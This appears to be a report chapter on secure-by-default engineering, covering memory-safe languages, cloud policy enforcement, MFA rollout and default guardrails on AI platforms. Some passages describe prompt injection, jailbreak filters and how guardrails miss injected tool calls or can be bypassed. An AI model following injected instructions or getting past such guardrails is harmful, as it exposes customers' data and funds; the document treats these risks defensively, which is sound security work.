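Google had advantages that many companies lack. Nearly all its code sits in one repository, every change needs a review, and everyone uses the same build system. Wang and colleagues list these among the reasons adoption takes little effort. A company whose teams each chose their own build tools would have to install the check many times and would probably miss some teams.

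### Memory-safe languages in Android

Android's developers changed the programming language they used. In C and C++, programmers must make sure that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as the space beyond the end of a list. According to *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024), such errors account for about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in Android and Google's Chrome browser. Testing finds only some of them. In one 2023 case, automated tests missed a serious flaw in an image library even though they covered 97.55% of the relevant file.

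Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most memory-safety errors by design. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour these languages for new code, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025, according to Kern's figures and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities can fall because other kinds have become more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, a drop of more than three-quarters. If the shares and the counts describe the same data, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to perhaps 150, so the falling share exaggerates the improvement. Rebert and Kern note that the Android team itself cautioned in 2022 that correlation does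 not necessarily mean causation.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one bug in about five million lines, which the team fixed before release. One bug is very little data, but the gap remains large even at the top of a standard 95% interval for a count of one. That upper limit is about 5.6 bugs, or 1.1 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that researchers have had much longer to find the bugs in the old code.

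The switch seems to have saved time too. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and about 25% less review time than C++ changes. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared similar-sized changes by overlapping groups of developers, but the developers may have picked easier jobs for Rust. If the savings are real, they help explain why Rust spread.

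Rust doesn't remove the risk entirely. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot fully check, and the near-miss arose in such code. A second safeguard, Android's hardened memory allocator, would have made that bug impossible to exploit. Developers who never write unsafe blocks still rely on ones written by other people. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, some of which ordinary code can trigger. Nearly every Rust program uses those libraries, so a bug in them can become a common-mode failure.

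### When developers see a warning

Many flaws are hard to address with a compiler rule, and for those a platform can only give warnings, which are easy to ignore. Rebert and Kern note that an automated tester for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has found more than 5,000 bugs, and that hundreds are unresolved at any given time.

At Facebook, the timing of warnings strongly affected whether developers acted on them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes the introduction of Infer, a tool that looks for bugs by examining code without running it. At first Infer ran overnight and produced a list of problems, which the company assigned to developers, who fixed almost none of them. Facebook then had Infer post its warnings as comments on new code while colleagues were reviewing it, and developers fixed more than 70%, even though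 the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

Developers fix more problems when the warning arrives during review, mostly for practical reasons. They still have the code in mind and have to change it anyway. By the time a batch report arrives, they are working on something else, and the report may have gone to the wrong person. Facebook did not run a randomised trial, but a rise in the fix rate from almost nothing to 70% is hard to explain any other way. If an AI platform emails teams a monthly list of failed safety tests, the teams will probably fix very few of the failures, as happened with Facebook's batch reports.

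### Products that shipped open

Insecure defaults can leave many users exposed. MongoDB, a popular database, used to ship without requiring a password, and older versions accepted connections from any network unless the administrator changed the settings. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and left ransom notes. Later that year, version 3.6 limited new installations to connections from the same machine by default, a restriction administrators could always have set themselves by following the documentation.

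AI tools have also shipped with insecure defaults. Ray, an open-source system for spreading machine-learning work over many computers, let anyone who could reach its job interface submit code to run. In *ShadowRay* (2024), the security company Oligo reported that attackers had used exposed Ray servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that it had designed Ray for use inside a trusted network, and disputed that the missing authentication was a vulnerability. That position is reasonable in principle, but it makes security depend on users following written advice.

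Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has a safer default because its standard installation accepts connections only from that computer. But it doesn't ask for a password, so a user who changes the network setting to reach the model from another device may open it to the whole internet. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported that they had observed about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama hosts over nearly ten months. The safe default was not enough, because users had a good reason to change it and nothing else protected them when they did.

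### PyTorch changes a default late

PyTorch developers usually saved their models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call almost any function. Loading a model from a stranger could therefore run the stranger's code. PyTorch's documentation warned about this, but the loading function allowed it by default.

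In October 2022, PyTorch added a safer option for loading models, `weights_only`, which loads a model's numbers and a limited set of simple objects and rejects everything else. For more than two years, users had to turn it on themselves. PyTorch began warning users in mid-2024 that the default would change, and made the option the default in version 2.6, in January 2025.

By then, many people had files that relied on the old behaviour. Some had stored an entire model object instead of only its numbers, and others had included settings or objects from other libraries. Programs that had loaded these files for years now stopped with an error. For example, PyTorch would not load the class that defined Ultralytics' image-recognition models for people who used them.

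A user could fix the problem properly by telling PyTorch which extra classes to trust, or by saving the file again in a simpler form. Setting `weights_only=False` was quicker, but it restored the old behaviour and its risk. The error message listed this option first, with a warning to use it only for files from a trusted source. Many users under time pressure probably stopped reading there. The setting then stays in the program until somebody removes it. Kern points out that cars handle this better, because traction control comes back on when the car restarts, even if the driver had switched it off.

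The safer option also had a flaw. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even when users had switched on `weights_only`. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

PyTorch was right to change the default, but the two-year delay made the change more disruptive because more files and programs came to depend on the unsafe behaviour every month. Google avoided some of this disruption by automatically exempting old code and applying the rule to new code. That is harder for an open-source library, whose maintainers cannot see their users' code or keep a list of exemptions for them.

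### What European law requires

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell software and connected devices in a secure default configuration, and to let users reset a product to its original state. Manufacturers can agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out.

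The Act leaves manufacturers to work out the correct settings from their own risk assessments, so much will depend on how regulators judge those assessments. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely outside these rules, although a company that builds it into a product for sale remains responsible for that product. A platform that a company runs only for its own teams is not on the market, so the insurer's sandbox would not fall under the Act.

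### Which AI hazards fit this method?

Network access suits this approach. The insurer could adopt the invariant that no program in a test job can connect to an address outside an approved list. The rule is exact, and one component can enforce it for every job if all traffic passes through that component. Unlike Google's special types, it also holds against hostile code, because the block sits outside the program. The next section describes how cloud platforms apply such rules across many accounts.

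It is difficult to choose which addresses to approve. Rebert and Kern warn that developers find it hard to write sandbox rules strict enough to help, and that unusual but harmless behaviour can violate them. Data can also leak through an approved address. For example, if test jobs may upload files to an internal package store that outsiders can read, they can expose customer data without breaking the rule.

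Another invariant could be that no credential for a live system, such as a password or access key, is ever readable inside a sandbox. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes two controls at Google that would support this. For sensitive roles, the production system typically runs a program only if there is proof that a trusted build system made it from reviewed code. Google also places "safe proxies" between engineers and live systems. These proxies can check each action, require a second person's approval and limit the rate of destructive commands. An AI agent could work through a similar proxy, which would hold the key and add it to permitted requests. The agent could still misuse requests that the proxy allows, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

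Secure defaults can also reduce some risks from a model's output. If a program passes a model's answer to a database, Google's library already treats that answer as untrusted, because no programmer wrote it, and allows it into the query only as data. Attacks through a model's input are much harder to stop. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model reads. This resembles SQL injection, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. Nobody has found an equivalent of SQL's placeholders that makes a model treat a passage purely as data.

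Harmful answers do not fit this approach. Google's engineers could replace "safely constructed" with a rule about where text came from, but the origin of a model's answer can't show whether it is harmful, since every answer comes from the same model. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger somebody else. A platform can guarantee that every answer passes through a guardrail, but the guardrail can only estimate whether an answer is harmful. If it misses 1% of harmful answers, 10,000 out of every million harmful answers will get through.

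## How do cloud platforms enforce rules across many teams?

Google can reject unsafe code automatically because nearly all its code passes through one build system. Cloud platforms can enforce rules in a similar way because engineers' actions reach the provider as requests, which its software can check before carrying them out. This is true whether an engineer clicks a button, runs a script or uses a coding agent. A customer can therefore write a rule once and have the provider apply it to hundreds of teams.

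Such rules work well on new requests but are much harder to apply to things teams have already built. Most of the figures on their benefits come from the providers themselves.

### One request, from sign-in to refusal

Suppose an engineer at the insurer wants to share test results with a contractor. The insurer uses Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, whose storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. The engineer plans to create a bucket and make it public. Each team has its own AWS account, and the insurer has grouped all the accounts under one "organisation", so an administrator can set rules for a bucket, an account or the whole company.

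When AWS receives a request, it first establishes who is making it and then gathers every policy that applies. A policy is a file that lists what someone may or may not do. If any policy explicitly denies the request, AWS refuses it. Otherwise, AWS checks the organisation's limits and then the permissions granted inside the account (AWS, 2025). With few exceptions, it refuses any request that no permission covers.

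The organisation sets limits on people's actions with a service control policy. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* stresses that such a policy grants nothing and only sets a maximum:

what a user can do = what the organisation permits ∩ what the account grants

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If the organisation permits storage and databases, and the account grants storage and machine rental, the engineer can use only storage. An account's administrator cannot override the organisation's limit, even by granting someone every permission AWS offers.

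Our engineer has permission to create S3 buckets, so AWS creates one. New buckets start with a setting called Block Public Access switched on. The engineer then tries to attach a policy that lets anyone read the files. The engineer is allowed to write bucket policies, but S3 also checks what the new policy would do and rejects it with the error "403 Access Denied". AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that someone with the right permission can delete the block and try again. The second attempt would succeed, so the block is a default that a team can switch off.

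The insurer can enforce the block on public access in two ways. AWS's *Block Public Access* recommends a service control policy that stops people removing the block. AWS checks for explicit denials first, so the engineer's command to delete the block would fail at that step. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* announced a second way, a single policy that blocks public access across an organisation. The engineer may still be able to switch off the bucket's own setting, but S3 applies the strictest setting at any level, so it would still reject the public policy. New accounts inherit the organisation's policy when they join.

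For this to work, S3 needs an exact definition of "public". According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a named account or a specific range of internet addresses. A wildcard, which stands for any value, doesn't count as fixed. Neither does an address range broader than "/8" in the older internet numbering system. A range of exactly /8 does count, so the insurer could open a bucket to about 16.8 million addresses without S3 classifying it as public.

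### How Azure and Google Cloud combine rules

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a similar system called Azure Policy. It checks requests to create or change resources before passing them to the service that would carry them out. Several rules can apply to one request, and Azure enforces all of them. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics* gives an example in which one rule allows new resources in a subscription only in the western United States, while another allows them in one group within that subscription only in the east. If both rules block violations, nobody can create anything in that group. Administrators could easily cause this conflict by setting rules without consulting each other.

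Google Cloud arranges projects in folders under an organisation. A project without its own policy inherits one from the nearest level above that has one, according to Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints*. If no level has a policy, Google's own default applies, and some of those defaults restrict what a customer can do. A policy lower down can override its parent, so a company has to be careful about who may write one. Google Cloud's *Create organization policies* shows how to limit that power to resources with a particular label, such as "development".

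### Four ways to respond

When a request breaks a rule, a cloud platform such as Azure can report it, refuse it, correct it, or accept it and add what is missing.

| Response | Azure's name | A new request that breaks the rule | A resource that already breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | `audit` | Azure accepts it and records the breach | Azure lists it as non-compliant |
| Refuse | `deny` | The request fails | Azure lists it but leaves it running |
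| Correct automatically | `modify` | Azure changes the setting, then proceeds | It stays the same until someone starts a repair task |
| Add what is missing | `deployIfNotExists` | Azure accepts it, then installs the missing part | It stays the same until someone starts a repair task |

A refusal alerts the engineer to the problem immediately but stops the work. Automatic correction lets the work continue, but the engineer may not notice the change and may later wonder why the bucket doesn't match the file that describes it. The last response, adding a missing safeguard, suits safeguards that are separate from the resource itself. In one of Microsoft's *Azure Policy pattern* examples, when someone creates a network in a region with no monitoring tool, Azure adds the tool.

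Azure corrects requests before it decides whether to refuse or report them, so a corrected request may never appear as a violation. This is convenient for engineers, but a platform group that counts only violations could conclude that nobody asks for unsafe settings any more.

In readable form, the insurer's rule might look like this:

```
rule "no public storage for model tests"
  applies to:  every bucket in the model-testing accounts
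  check when:  someone creates or changes a bucket

  if the bucket allows public access
     and it has no current exemption:
        refuse the request
        show "Use the contractor file share, or ask for an exemption."
```

The providers' formats are stricter but have much the same parts. Because the rule is a text file, the platform group can keep it with its other code, have a colleague review each change and test it on sample requests. Engineers call this policy as code. The group can change one line to make the rule refuse requests that break it instead of only reporting them.

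### The same check inside a Kubernetes cluster

Many teams run test and training jobs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A cloud account's rules govern the cluster but usually not the programs running on it, so Kubernetes has its own check, called admission control.

In Kubernetes, a team submits a file describing the job it wants to run. The cluster's central server checks who sent the file and whether that person may start jobs. Admission control then examines the contents. Some rules can correct the file, and others then accept or reject the result. Kubernetes saves and starts the job only if the file passes.

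For example, a job's file can request direct use of the host machine's network, which often puts the job outside the cluster's own traffic rules. The insurer could add an admission rule:

```
if the job uses the host machine's network
   and it has no current exemption:
      refuse the job
```

Azure Policy can apply rules to programs inside a cluster, and Microsoft says the available responses include reporting a violation and refusing the request. Admission control only checks requests, so a job that started before the rule took effect keeps running. This matters little for a test that finishes in an hour, but more for a storage bucket that can last for years.

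### Trying a rule before enforcing it

A mistaken rule can stop every team's work at once. AWS warns that if an administrator removes the standard policy permitting everything and doesn't replace it, every action in the organisation's ordinary accounts will fail. It advises customers to create a separate group for testing and move accounts into it one or a few at a time.

Azure and Google Cloud also let customers test a rule without enforcing it. Google Cloud's *Test organization policies* describes a "dry-run" mode, in which the platform logs each violation but lets the action go ahead. Suppose the insurer does this for a month and finds 60 requests for public storage: 45 from one badly written script, ten made by mistake and five for real public websites. The platform group can fix the script and exempt the websites before it starts refusing requests. After that, anyone who requests public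 storage by mistake will get a useful error message. A month's trial can still miss something rare, such as a script that publishes a report once a year.

Enforcement usually begins with new resources, in stages. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* describes switching a rule to "deny" in one region, running automated tests to confirm that it works, and then gradually widening it. For rules that make corrections, it starts with the least critical systems. Once the rule works for new resources, the group can apply it to existing ones. The group should also set a date for each stage, because a rule left in report-only mode doesn't block anything.

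### Why existing resources are the hard part

A rule that rejects noncompliant requests to create storage buckets does not affect buckets that already exist. For example, Google Cloud's *Available constraints* states that a constraint requiring customers to manage their own encryption keys is not retroactive, so someone has to reconfigure or recreate older resources by hand.

Buckets that predate the rule can remain after the project ends. If the insurer has 1,000 buckets when the rule starts, adds 300 a year and deletes none, then after three years it will have created only 900 of its 1,900 buckets (47%) under the rule. The older ones may also be riskier, since people built them under looser rules and some of their owners have left. Google had the same problem with cross-site scripting, where old, exempt code accounted for a growing share of the remaining reports.

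Finding old public buckets is easy. Azure, for instance, checks existing resources against its rules every 24 hours. Deciding what to do about each bucket takes longer. It might hold a public website or data that another company downloads every night, and automatically closing public access would break either. Somebody has to find the owner, ask what the bucket is for, and then close it or record an exemption.

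When a customer turns on Amazon's full block for an account, S3 ignores the permissions that made existing buckets public but does not delete them. If closing a bucket breaks something, an administrator can reverse the change in seconds. But keeping the old permissions is also a hazard. Suppose the insurer's block covers 40 buckets with forgotten public policies. If an administrator removes the block two years later while investigating a fault, any of the 40 buckets that lacks its own block becomes public again.

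### Amazon closes new storage to the public

In April 2023 AWS made Block Public Access the default for all new S3 buckets, for every customer. New buckets had always been private, but until then a single bad policy could make a bucket created by a program public. Amazon had offered Block Public Access since 2018 and had already switched it on for buckets that people created through its website. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) gave customers almost four months' warning that the same default would apply to buckets created any other way, including through scripts and templates. AWS (2023) reported that the rollout began on 5 April and had reached every region by 28 April.

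Amazon left existing buckets unchanged. AWS's *ACCT.08* warns that people can still expose buckets created before 28 April 2023 by mistake, and advises customers to block public access to them. Amazon was probably right not to do this itself, since it couldn't tell which buckets were public on purpose, such as those hosting websites. But that left the fix to customers, and those with the riskiest buckets were the least likely to read the advice.

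AWS's announcements contain no figures on how many customers removed the block or how many leaks it prevented. Amazon's rollout would allow a fairly good test, because buckets created through the website already had the block and could serve as a comparison group. If the default works, the share of script-made buckets that become public should fall after April 2023, while the share for website-made buckets should stay about the same. Amazon has the records to check this. Outsiders can search for open buckets by guessing names, but they cannot easily tell when or how a customer created one.

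### Microsoft makes a second sign-in step standard

Microsoft has published far more numbers about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft first tried to persuade its business customers to use MFA, then offered it for free, then turned it on by default. In November 2023, it reported how many of those customers' users had MFA at each stage.

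| Microsoft's approach | Share of monthly active users with MFA |
|---|---|
| Promotion of an optional feature, 2017 | 0.7% |
| Free to all customers, about a year after the 2018 change | 1.8% |
| On by default for new customers, from 2019 | More than 25% |
| Default extended to some existing customers, from 2022 | Just over 37% |

Making MFA free raised its use by about one percentage point in a year. Use rose much faster after Microsoft introduced the default, called "security defaults", but working from home also increased, and Microsoft attributes part of the rise to the pandemic. It also reports that security defaults account for more than half of all MFA use on the service, or more than 18 of the 37 percentage points, though some of those customers would have adopted MFA anyway.

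Microsoft says that over 80% of new tenants, each of which is one organisation's set of accounts and settings, kept security defaults on. The figure was 94% among existing tenants, but Microsoft had started with the easiest cases. Weinert (2022) wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that the rollout would begin with customers who had never tried security defaults, had no sign-in rules of their own and were not using old programs that the change would break. Many also had no IT staff. The 94% therefore indicates how often customers keep a default when few of them have a reason to turn it off.

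Microsoft's headline figure for how much harm the default prevented is 80%, but it has used two different comparisons. In 2022 Weinert compared tenants that had security defaults with all tenants, and in 2023 Microsoft compared them with tenants that didn't. Neither is a before-and-after measurement. The tenants without the default include large companies with their own sign-in rules, which have more accounts that could be compromised and attract more determined attackers. Microsoft does not say whether it adjusted for size. If it counted compromises per tenant, small tenants would look safer even if MFA had no effect.

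Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), also at Microsoft, used the company's data to compare individual accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* Specialists reviewed suspicious activity on business accounts between April and September 2022, and the researchers used a random sample to extrapolate from the confirmed cases to all accounts. They estimated that attackers compromised 0.0079% of accounts with multifactor authentication and 1.0071% of those without, a 99.2% lower rate for the protected accounts.

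Accounts with MFA may belong to more careful organisations, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Meyer and colleagues partly avoided this problem with a second test, of 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers already had the password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's phone app slightly under 1%.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) works very well on the accounts that use it, but the bigger problem is that too few accounts do. If every account faced the same risk and MFA prevented 99% of compromises, raising its use from 1.8% to 37% would reduce total compromises by only about 35%.

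### From a default to a requirement

Microsoft has since made MFA compulsory for people who manage resources in its public Azure cloud. It began requiring MFA for sign-ins to Azure's administration websites in October 2024, and reported that the requirement covered all tenants for the main Azure site by March 2025. In October 2025 it began gradually extending the requirement to people who create, change or delete resources through command-line tools and other programs. Customers with complex systems could postpone this second phase until July 2026.

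According to Microsoft's documentation, customers cannot opt out of the rule, although they can ask support staff to lift the second phase temporarily. The rule covers test tenants and even "break-glass" accounts, which companies keep for emergencies when normal sign-in fails. Exempting those accounts would be risky because a stolen one can do as much damage as any other.

The MFA requirement does not cover workload identities, the separate logins that companies create for programs. A program can't confirm a sign-in on a phone, so these logins need other protection. An AI team's coding agent therefore has to satisfy the requirement if it signs in as an engineer, but not if it uses its own workload identity.

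Microsoft has also changed the default itself. Security defaults used to have a single switch, so a company with one old email program that couldn't handle modern sign-in might have had to turn off every protection. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Security Defaults Adds Individual Controls For MFA And Authentication Protection*, describes a trial, open to selected customers on the free plan, that splits the defaults into four rules with separate switches. A company could then turn off the rule that causes trouble and keep the other three. This will probably preserve more protection overall, but it also makes each rule easier to remove.

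### What these rules miss

A cloud rule can check a storage bucket's settings but not what the files mean, so it treats a public bucket of brochures the same as a public bucket of medical claims. An insurer could label each bucket by content and write a rule that checks the labels, but an engineer enters each label and may get it wrong.

A cloud rule can't determine intent. The same request to make a storage bucket public could come from someone publishing a website, someone who has misread the instructions, or a thief. AWS has a separate tool that lists public buckets and lets owners record which ones they meant to be public. The record is useful for later reviews, but it only shows that somebody confirmed the setting.

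Service control policies do not apply to the organisation's own management account, to certain roles that AWS services use, or to users from other companies. If a team's bucket policy gives a supplier access, the insurer's service control policies will not restrict what the supplier's staff do with the bucket. AWS also has resource control policies, which apply to the bucket instead of the person. Neither type of policy applies to downloaded copies of a file. The rule against public storage does not stop an engineer from copying customer data to a laptop and uploading it to a personal account elsewhere, because this never makes the insurer's bucket public.

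## How can AI platforms make guardrails, logging and evaluation automatic?

Like cloud platforms, AI platforms can apply safeguards for every team. They can send every request through a guardrail, log what happened and block the release of untested versions, with little or no work by the team. But the guardrail may still make mistakes, nobody may read the logs, and the tests may cover the wrong things.

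Providers also set different defaults. An insurer that changed no settings would have four harm filters on Microsoft's platform and no guardrail on Amazon's.

### One request, four checks

Suppose the insurer builds a customer-service agent, a model that can act through tools. It answers questions, looks up claims and pays small refunds. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers.

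A customer's message first goes through an input check. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a guardrail can look for harmful content, topics the company has ruled out, particular words and sensitive information. If it finds a problem, the customer gets a preset refusal. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output check examines the answer before the customer sees it.

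These two checks are enough for a simple chatbot, but an agent also sends data to tools and gets data back. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that a model-level guardrail does not check a tool call between the model's decision to use the tool and the tool's execution. If the model puts one customer's address into a web search, the search will run. Agents can also pass bad data to one another unchecked.

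A fuller design therefore adds a check before each tool call and another on each result. Microsoft offers all four checks in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but the two tool checks are still in preview and cover only agents built with Foundry's agent service.

AWS publishes sample code for adding the missing checks to an agent. The code checks only the latest customer message and any plain-text tool parameters, so it would skip a parameter containing a list. These gaps are acceptable in a demonstration, but teams copy sample code into their own agents.

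Some tool checks can be exact. AWS's agent gateway can apply rules to each tool call, and AWS gives an example that amounts to this:

```
allow the tool "process refund"
   when the user is "refund-agent"
   and the amount is less than $500
```

The gateway refuses any call that no rule allows. This is an invariant like those in Google's libraries, but the gateway enforces it outside the agent's code. Even a persuasive customer cannot get the agent to pay a $600 refund through that gateway. The agent could still pay one through a tool the team had connected another way, since the rules apply only to traffic AWS routes through the gateway.

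AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (June 2026) announced that the gateway can also run content guardrails. A platform group can now put both kinds of check in the gateway, so the team building the agent doesn't have to remember to add them.

### What is on by default?

Bedrock applies a guardrail only when a request specifies one or an administrator has imposed one. Without a guardrail, a team still has whatever cautious behavior the developer trained into the model.

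Microsoft turns on many more safeguards by default. Its *Configure content filters* describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm that block medium- and high-severity material in both prompts and answers. A check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, is also on by default. Any customer can change the severity thresholds or switch off the jailbreak check, but customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the four harm filters.

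Microsoft leaves its check for indirect attacks, which are prompt injections hidden in documents, off by default. For an agent that reads customers' letters, these attacks may be a greater danger than direct ones. The check works only if someone has written code in the application to mark which parts of a prompt came from a document, so Microsoft couldn't protect every team just by turning it on.

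Default filters may also be less effective in some languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others. An insurer with many Polish-speaking customers might therefore get less protection from the same default setting.

Google has moved towards fewer default filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google argues that the models themselves are safe enough for most uses, but it always blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children.

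That argument has some force, because a well-trained model refuses many harmful requests without a filter and understands context better than a small classifier. But a separate filter is useful mainly when the model's own judgement fails, and the default removes that second check. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* adds that the "off" setting returns no safety metadata. A team using it therefore can't see what the filter would have caught, which it would need to know to decide whether to turn the filter on.

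Even the same threshold can mean different things on different services. The Gemini API's filters use the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google Cloud's version of the same service uses both probability and severity by default. A team that moves between them and keeps its threshold at "medium" may get different results.

### One rule for every team

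Since April 2026, Amazon Bedrock customers have been able to apply one guardrail to every model call in their organisation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator creates the guardrail in the organisation's management account, fixes a version so that nobody can alter it, and attaches a policy to some or all accounts. Teams in those accounts then get the guardrail without having to mention it in their code.

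If a team has its own guardrail, Bedrock applies it along with the default one and uses the stricter setting where they overlap, so the team can add protections but can't remove the default ones.

Callers can tag the parts of a prompt they want checked, which saves money when the rest is text the company wrote itself. But if the organisation's rule respects those tags, a team can leave risky text unchecked by not tagging it. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written for a preview version, advised administrators to ignore the tags, but its sample policy was set to honour them, so anyone who copied it got the weaker rule. The newer format in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* checks everything unless an administrator chooses otherwise, which is a better default.

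Some models, such as those that turn text into numbers for searching, don't support guardrails. Under an organisation-wide rule, Bedrock rejects calls to these models unless the administrator lists them as exceptions. AWS also warns that a malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fail, so the mistake blocks calls instead of silently letting them run without the guardrail.

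Microsoft's organisation-wide rules are weaker. An administrator can set minimum guardrails for a whole subscription, list exceptions and see which model deployments fall short. A "Fix now" button opens the settings of a non-compliant deployment. But the ready-made content-filter policies that Microsoft listed in early 2026 could only be set to report violations or turned off.

On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model instead of adding to it. If the model has a strict violence filter and the agent has a lenient one, the lenient one applies. A developer can also specify a different filter in a single request, which overrides the deployment's filter for that call. A scan that compares deployments with the organisation's minimum would probably not detect this override.

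Microsoft's overview describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, but it is the strictest because it blocks content of low severity and above. The overview also describes "high" as the most restrictive, when it is the least. An administrator who relied on these descriptions to choose the strongest filter would choose the weakest.

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains how an organisation can set a minimum, called a floor, that new filter templates have to meet. However, a project can override an inherited floor with its own or disable it. Either change requires a particular permission, so the floor's reliability depends on how well the organisation controls that permission. The administrator must also choose between inspecting requests and blocking them, and a floor set to inspect lets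 everything through.

| Service | If a team does nothing | What a team can loosen | What an organisation can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail | Only its own additions | One guardrail on every call, with the strictest setting winning |
| Microsoft Foundry | Four harm filters at medium, plus a jailbreak check | Thresholds and the jailbreak check; harm filters go off only with approval | Minimum settings, with reports of violations |
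| Google Model Armor | No floor | Inherited floors, if it has the permission | Minimum settings for templates |
| Gemini API | Core harms blocked; adjustable filters off | Any adjustable filter | Model Armor, as a separate service |

Microsoft therefore has the best defaults for a small firm that will never change its settings. For a large company whose platform team wants to enforce a rule, Amazon has the best tool, but someone at the company has to set it up.

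### How often are the filters wrong?

In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images). This figure is a best case, and it doesn't show how much harmless content the same settings block.

Similar filters look much worse in independent tests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guardrail models that anyone can download on 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text.

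| Guardrail model | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% |

These averages weight each dataset equally, and the datasets are full of deliberate attacks, including some that content filters weren't mainly built to catch. The researchers work at Microsoft but did not test Microsoft's own filter, or Amazon's or Google's. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use 0.88 as the effectiveness of a guardrail in the three-factor model. A value near 0.5 would be a safer guess for determined attackers.

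Because most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. Suppose the insurer gets a million messages and one in a thousand is harmful. A guardrail with GPT-OSS-Safeguard's error rates would catch 510 harmful messages, miss 490 and wrongly block about 60,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct. The false-alarm rate is probably far lower on everyday insurance questions than on these datasets, but it would have to be very low before most blocks were correct.

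Commercial filters vary just as widely. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on harmless questions related to the European Union's AI Act. Azure's content filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of them and Bedrock's flagged 28%. Across the 27 rules in that test, Bedrock's rate ranged from zero to 94%. Azure's low rate doesn't show that its filter can tell harmless questions from harmful ones, because a filter that rarely flagged either kind would also have a low rate.

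Guardrails are even harder to apply to tool use. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guardrail models recognised unsafe tool calls when the user had openly asked for something malicious, but did much worse when a prompt injection caused the call. Many also flagged harmless calls just because an injection appeared earlier in the conversation, which would let an attacker stop an agent from working by sending it a suspicious document.

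Stacking guardrails, as Bedrock does, reduces misses but raises false alarms. If two filters wrongly flag 6% and 7% of harmless messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag almost 13%. Their misses would fall to about a quarter if those were also unrelated, but two filters trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks.

### What should an agent's log contain?

Because guardrails miss so much, a company needs a way to find out afterwards what happened. For an agent, the useful record is a trace, which lists every step of one run in order. Microsoft says Foundry's traces include inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls, outputs, delays and costs.

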